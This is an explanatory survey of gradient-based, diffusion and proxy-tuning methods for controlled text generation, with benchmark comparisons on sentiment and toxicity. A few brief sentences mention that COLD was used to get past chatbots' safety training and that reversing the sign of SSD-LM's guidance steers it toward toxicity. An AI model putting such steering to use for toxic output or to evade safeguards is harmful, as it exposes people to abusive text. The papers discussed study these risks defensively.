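In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) showed that MuCoLa, COLD and a third gradient-based method all fail to sample from their target distributions, no matter how long they run. MuCoLa uses only the energy's gradient at real token embeddings, which doesn't determine how the energies of different texts compare. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, at −1 and +1, and the energy has zero gradient at both but is 3 units lower at +1. Only the noise then moves the text, so MuCoLa spends half its time at each token. A correct sampler would spend about 20 times as long at +1 as at −1, since *e*³ ≈ 20.

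Du and colleagues calculated MuCoLa's long-run behaviour exactly for a toy language model with two tokens. MuCoLa came fairly close to the target for some step sizes but didn't match it exactly for any, while COLD was far off. They then used MuCoLa to sample from GPT-2 without any constraint and compared the energies of its samples with those of 2,000 ordinary samples. The energy of MuCoLa's samples fell at first and then levelled off at the wrong value.

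Their remedy is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which treats each update as a proposal and sometimes rejects it. If the proposed text is a quarter as probable as the current one, and the move is equally likely in both directions, the sampler accepts it 25 percent of the time. When the two directions aren't equally likely, the rule corrects for the difference. Applying the rule to MuCoLa would require calculating the probability that noise followed by projection turns one text into another, which takes too much computation. Their sampler, p-NCG, avoids this by choosing from real tokens directly. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each token would lower the energy, and it penalises distant tokens because the estimate is reliable only nearby. A second sampler, GwL, changes one token at a time, which works better once a sentence has taken shape.

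To test control, Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on short restaurant descriptions and asked for 20 sentences of 20 tokens for each of seven types of food.

| Method | Right type of food | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 |

The gap is large, but the version of MuCoLa in this test used a fixed classifier weight instead of multipliers, so the original might have done better or worse. The test also used a different target from the one MuCoLa was meant to reach. Du and colleagues sample from the language model's probability multiplied by a power of the classifier's, which favours the right food without setting a threshold. Their samplers are correct for that target. Du and colleagues did not test toxicity.

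### Later samplers

Others have since used MuCoLa as a baseline. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) blame its results on small moves through a continuous space, which change too few words. Their method, DAB, instead writes repeated drafts from left to right. After each draft, it uses the constraint's gradient to pick a guide token for every position, and the next draft favours tokens with embeddings close to the guides. DAB returns the draft that best meets the constraint, so its output isn't a true sample either.

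Pynadath and Zhang reran MuCoLa on 1,000 of the toxicity prompts and on the 15 sentiment prompts. They also ran BOLT, a 2023 method that tunes biases on the logits, and LM-Steer, which learns a change to the model's embeddings from training data.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity test) | Positive sentiment (Yelp) | Positive sentiment (film) | Perplexity (sentiment test) |
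|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.269 | 58.0 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 34.8 |
| COLD | 0.266 | 38.9 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.264 | 27.3 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 9.9 |
| LM-Steer | 0.265 | 52.7 | 0.900 | 0.948 | 72.2 |
| DAB | 0.211 | 25.6 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 11.8 |

DAB had the lowest average maximum toxicity, but its share of toxic results was 6.8 percent, the same as BOLT's and only slightly below MuCoLa's 7.6 percent. The methods differed more clearly in fluency, and MuCoLa's perplexity on the toxicity prompts was almost double the 29.92 that Kumar and colleagues had reported. DAB also generated text more than twice as fast as BOLT. Pynadath and Zhang warn that people could use DAB for harmful purposes, as others had already used COLD to get past chatbots' safety training.

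MuCoLa did far worse in a harder test in *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method that has a language model rewrite its text until it passes classifiers for emotion, style, tone and topic. On stories that had to combine several such properties, MuCoLa's accuracy was 25 to 28 percent, compared with 80 to 89 percent for prompting a language model. For toxicity, Li and colleagues had the methods rewrite posts from a notoriously abusive forum. The toxicity scores were 0.58 for MuCoLa, 0.29 for prompting and 0.12 for C3TG, though another table in the paper lists C3TG at 0.24. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because cleaning up abusive posts is a different task from continuing a harmless prompt. The rankings also differed, with BOLT doing well in Pynadath and Zhang's toxicity test but getting the worst score here, 0.76.

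All these comparisons come from researchers promoting their own methods. Lorandi and Belz (2026), who had no method to promote, ran 12 systems, including DExperts, GeDi and BOLT, on shared datasets for *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, with three classifiers for sentiment. Most systems did worse than their developers had first reported. The study covered sentiment, topic and keywords, but it did not include MuCoLa or test toxicity.

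## SSD-LM and later work: diffusion models, ready-made classifiers and combined models

MuCoCO and MuCoLa revise a whole text at once, but the models they steer learned only to predict the next token. SSD-LM, a diffusion model, learns to revise during training. Diffusion models are best known for generating images. Researchers train such a model by adding random noise to an image and having the model recover the original. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

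Diffusion is harder to apply to text than to images, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Diffusion models also usually refine the whole output together, which fixes its length in advance. Han and colleagues add the noise to logits, which are numbers and so can change slightly. They generate text from left to right in blocks of 25 tokens, so it can have any length. SSD-LM can revise any token in the current block, for example to remove an insult, but it can't revise finished blocks.

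### Adding and removing noise

SSD-LM represents each token by a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The token itself gets +5 and all the others get −5. SSD-LM uses RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so after softmax the right token has a probability of only about 0.30, because the small probabilities of all the wrong tokens add up. With a vocabulary of four tokens, it would be 0.9999. Han and colleagues call the representation "almost-one-hot", a name that would fit better if they had used 8 instead of 5, which would give a probability of 0.99. Even with 5, the right token is about 22,000 times as probable as any other.

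For training, Han and colleagues mix these logits with noise:

noisy logits = √a × clean logits + √(1 − a) × noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 5, and *a* falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 5,000 levels. When *a* is 0.5, the right token's logit averages 3.5 and the others average −3.5, each with a standard deviation of 3.5, so more than 1,000 wrong tokens typically have a higher logit than the right one. To recover the text, the model also has to use the rest of the block and the text before it.

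Each training example is a 200-token stretch of web text. The algorithm picks a random position for the block and a random noise level, and trains the model to give the original tokens a high probability. Han and colleagues started from RoBERTa-large, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and trained it for six days on 32 graphics cards. Training is less efficient than for an autoregressive model, which learns from every token in the stretch instead of only the 25 in the block.

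To write a block, SSD-LM starts with random logits and repeats three steps, usually 1,000 or 2,500 times:

1. The model reads the earlier text and the noisy block, and predicts logits for the clean block.
2. At each position, the algorithm samples one of the likelier tokens and encodes it as +5 and −5 again.
3. It adds fresh noise, slightly less than the time before.

In one example, SSD-LM continued an article about the Cassini spacecraft's last phase at Saturn. With 600 of the 2,500 diffusion steps left for a block of text, the model had written that this phase would let scientists "study the effects of Grand Impact". A hundred steps later, it had replaced this with "see the interior of its atmosphere", and the text hardly changed after that.

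### Guidance from a ready-made classifier

Steering takes place between the first and second steps:

new logits = predicted logits + λ × gradient of the classifier's score

The gradient measures how the classifier's score for the wanted property changes with a small change in each logit, and λ sets how strongly the gradient shifts the logits. If the gradient is 0.002 for "wonderful" and −0.002 for "terrible", a λ of 500 raises the logit for "wonderful" by 1 and lowers the logit for "terrible" by 1. This multiplies the odds of "wonderful" against "terrible" by about 7.4.

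A classifier normally looks up one embedding for each token. In SSD-LM it receives probabilities instead, so at each position it averages the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by those probabilities. Its trained weights don't have to change. It only has to use the same tokenizer as SSD-LM, so that each logit refers to the same token in both models. Han and colleagues downloaded a sentiment classifier for Twitter posts from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It hadn't been trained on noisy text and didn't need to be, because it scores SSD-LM's current guess at the clean block.

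Diffusion-LM, which came out a few months before SSD-LM, can't use ready-made classifiers because it learns its own word embeddings. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022), Li, Thickstun and colleagues add noise to these embeddings, which have 16 or 128 numbers per word. Each new goal requires a classifier trained on the noisy embeddings.

Diffusion-LM does, however, provide better evidence than SSD-LM that writing from left to right is a handicap. Li and colleagues set it goals that concern the structure of a sentence, and compared it with FUDGE and with a GPT-2 fine-tuned for each goal:

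| Goal | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a given fact | 69.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Follow a sequence of parts of speech | 27.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Match a whole parse tree | 17.9 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| Put a given type of phrase in a given place | 54.2 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Have a given length | 46.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The scores are success rates, except for the parse trees, where they measure overlap with the target. According to Li and colleagues, one early mistake makes FUDGE's classifier give every continuation a low probability, so it no longer provides useful guidance. Diffusion-LM can make up for such a mistake. In one sentence, it wrote a phrase one word too long, then dropped a conjunction so that the rest still fitted. Toxicity and sentiment don't depend on exact positions, so revision probably helps less with them. Diffusion-LM was also small, with 80 million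 parameters, and it predicted text less well than an equivalent autoregressive model.

### The sentiment test

Han and colleagues gave SSD-LM the 15 short prompts from the MuCoLa sentiment test and asked for 20 positive and 20 negative continuations of each. That makes 600 texts at each of three lengths. An outside classifier trained on Yelp reviews judged whether each text had the wanted sentiment. These are the results for 50 tokens:

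| Method | Wanted sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 99.2% | 107.3 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| DExperts | 94.8% | 37.1 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| SSD-LM | 94.1% | 23.1 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| MuCoLa | 86.0% | 27.8 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Mix and Match | 68.6% | 122.3 | – | – |

Mix and Match, which Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick published in 2022, is the only other method in the table that works with ready-made classifiers. It revises text using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Its texts passed the internal classifier 93.8 percent of the time, 25 percentage points more often than they passed the outside one, which suggests that many passed only because of the internal classifier's weaknesses. For SSD-LM, the gap was 5 points.

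SSD-LM did almost as well as DExperts without needing specially trained language models. But Han and colleagues tried dozens of settings for SSD-LM and reported the best, while they took the baseline figures from earlier papers. SSD-LM's low perplexity also doesn't show that its steering harms fluency less, because the other methods steer different language models. A fairer measure would be how much steering changes SSD-LM's own perplexity on these prompts, but the results table doesn't include that.

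SSD-LM's advantage over MuCoLa depends on text length. At 20 tokens both scored about 88 percent, but at 12 tokens SSD-LM fell to 79.3 percent while MuCoLa reached 89.0. One possible reason is that SSD-LM had to write blocks of 12 tokens after training only on blocks of 25. Shorter texts also leave less room to express a sentiment, but that applies to both methods.

Without steering, SSD-LM wrote about as well as GPT-2. Han and colleagues compared them using MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with a best score of 100. For 50-token continuations, SSD-LM scored 97.9 and the largest GPT-2, which has four times as many parameters, scored 97.0. At that setting, however, SSD-LM's perplexity was 30.7, compared with 17.8 for human text and 10.3 for GPT-2. Another setting lowered SSD-LM's perplexity to 20.6, closer to human text than any GPT-2,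 but also lowered its MAUVE score to 96.5. When both were trained on short stories, SSD-LM beat Diffusion-LM by much more, with MAUVE scores of 87 and 46. Part of that gap may come from SSD-LM starting with the weights of an existing language model. When Han and colleagues tried starting Diffusion-LM the same way, it produced nonsense.

SSD-LM takes 25 seconds to write one block of 25 tokens with 1,000 steps. At that speed, it would take about 72 days on one graphics card to write the 250,000 continuations required for MuCoLa's toxicity test, if it wrote them one at a time.

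Han and colleagues suggest that future work could use SSD-LM's controls to reduce toxicity, but they did not test this. They also warn that people could use the same controls to produce biased, toxic or false text. This would take little effort, since reversing the sign of λ steers the model towards toxicity instead of away from it. Ready-made classifiers also make misuse easier, because nobody has to train one. Han and colleagues therefore call for research on detecting steered text.

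### Combining a large model with a small one

In *David helps Goliath* (2023), Han, Kumar and colleagues enlarged SSD-LM to 13 billion parameters and called the result SSD-2. They started from the weights of OPT, a family of autoregressive models, and fine-tuned SSD-2 to follow instructions. To save time, SSD-2 takes its previous prediction as input at each step and skips the last 40 percent of the steps, which rarely change anything. The 13-billion-parameter model still takes 48 seconds to generate 25 tokens.

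Their main experiment was about privacy. Someone may want a large model's help without showing it their documents. A model 100 times smaller, which can run on the user's own device, therefore reads the documents, and the two models combine their logits at every step:

0.8 × large model + 0.4 × small model with documents − 0.2 × small model without documents

Subtracting the logits that the small model produces without the documents emphasises what the documents add, much as DExperts subtracts an anti-expert's logits. In the test, Wikipedia passages stood in for the private documents. Nine annotators compared SSD-2's answers with those of two OPT models combined in the same way. They preferred SSD-2 for 43 of 94 prompts and OPT for 25, and had no preference for the other 26.

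The comparison overstates SSD-2's advantage because combining the models made OPT worse. When GPT-3.5 rated factual accuracy on a ten-point scale, adding the small model raised SSD-2's score from 9.34 to 9.63 but lowered OPT's from 9.64 to 9.51. OPT alone was therefore about as accurate as SSD-2 combined with the small model, but the annotators never compared those two. When GPT-4 judged the large models without the small one, it preferred the fine-tuned OPT to the fine-tuned SSD-2 in 59 percent of cases. Han and colleagues suspect that SSD-2 needed more training. None of these tests measured safety.

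Han and Tsvetkov also worked on combining autoregressive models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied the DExperts rule to models far larger than GPT-2:

new logits = large untuned model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

The difference between the small models reflects the effect of tuning, and proxy-tuning adds it to a large untuned model. Liu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models. The small tuned model was the 7-billion-parameter chat version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

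Liu and colleagues tested toxicity with ToxiGen, in which each prompt lists hateful sentences about one of 14 groups of people. The model should not add another. They used 200 prompts per group, and a RoBERTa classifier judged one response to each.

| Model | Toxic responses | Arithmetic problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B tuned | 0.0% | 23.0% | 81.3% |
| 13B untuned | 70.4% | 6.6% | 49.1% |
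| 13B proxy-tuned | 0.1% | 26.4% | 82.0% |
| 13B tuned | 0.0% | 32.4% | 80.4% |
| 70B untuned | 67.4% | 9.6% | 53.9% |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 0.0% | 32.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B tuned | 0.0% | 51.8% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning eliminated almost all the toxic responses, but the small chat model already produced none. The benefit of the large model is greater ability, such as solving more arithmetic problems, and proxy-tuning keeps that ability without bringing back the large model's toxicity. These figures can't be compared with MuCoLa's, because the ToxiGen test uses one response per prompt instead of the worst of 25. The tasks also differ, because MuCoLa had to continue the prompt, whereas the proxy-tuned model in Liu and colleagues' printed example refuses to continue the list and objects to it.

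The tuning can also be too strong. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the difference by numbers between 0.2 and 2, higher values made answers more truthful. But the answers were most informative at 0.4, and higher values made the model decline more questions.

Proxy-tuning ran about 1.5 times slower than a tuned 70-billion-parameter model and 2.4 times slower than a tuned 13-billion-parameter one, though running the three models in parallel removes most of the delay. It also requires the large model's logits, which companies often withhold. OpenAI revealed only the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5, so Liu and colleagues could apply proxy-tuning to it only on multiple-choice questions. A small model trained on recent news raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

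The models normally also have to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this by combining predictions for the next byte instead of the next token. Steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models gave better results than either the untuned Llama or the small tuned model alone.

### Diffusion models since 2025

Most language models are still autoregressive, but diffusion models have become much more capable. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the similarly sized Llama 3 in mathematical reasoning and Chinese.

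LLaDA and Dream, another large public model, start from masked tokens, like the models that Tomasi and colleagues steered, whereas SSD-LM starts from noisy logits. A revealed token normally stays unchanged, so these models lose much of the ability to revise that distinguished SSD-LM. Some methods restore it by masking tokens again. Other models, including DiffusionGemma (2026), use random tokens instead of masks, and any token can change at any step.

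Block diffusion models also write text in blocks, as SSD-LM does, working from left to right and using masks within each block. *CtrlDiff* (Huang and Tang, 2025) adds classifier steering and a component that chooses each block's length. It can't simply add a gradient as SSD-LM does, because a token is either masked or revealed, with no state in between. Scoring every possible block is infeasible, since 25 positions and 50,000 tokens allow about 10¹¹⁷ combinations. CtrlDiff instead considers each position separately while keeping the others fixed, which leaves 1.25 million candidates. It needs a classifier trained on partly masked text, so it loses the advantage of using ready-made classifiers.

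According to a classifier, 84.1 percent of CtrlDiff's texts had the wanted sentiment, compared with 78.8 percent of PPLM's. Human judges put CtrlDiff's figure at 84.9 percent. Tripling the guidance strength raised the classifier's figure for CtrlDiff to 90.5 percent, but it also raised perplexity from 35.2 to 56.7. Huang and Tang did not test toxicity or compare CtrlDiff with SSD-LM, MuCoLa or DExperts.

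Yusuf, Jiang and Park did test guidance for safety. Their method, SAD, needs no classifier and no further training, only 500 to 1,000 examples of unsafe text. At each step, it finds the examples that best match the tokens revealed so far and works out which tokens they would put in the remaining positions. It then moves the model's probabilities away from those tokens:

new probability = model's probability + strength × (model's probability − unsafe probability)

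If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.2, the unsafe examples give it 0.5 and the correction strength is 0.3, the new probability is 0.11. The unsafe examples have the same role as the anti-expert in DExperts. SAD applies this correction only in the early steps, because correcting throughout can make the text worse.

Yusuf and colleagues write that SAD steers text towards "provably safe regions". The proof requires a steering strength that depends on how likely the current text is to be unsafe, and calculating it would require going through almost all the training data at every step. SAD approximates it instead. In a follow-up, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), Yusuf, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no theoretical guarantee of safety.

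The first paper reports that SAD substantially reduced unsafe output while keeping the text fluent. The follow-up introduces SADDER, which applies SAD only at positions where the model's internal activations are closer to their average for harmful responses than to their average for safe ones. Yusuf and colleagues report that SADDER improves on SAD's trade-off between safety and text quality. They tested it on unsafe continuations and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
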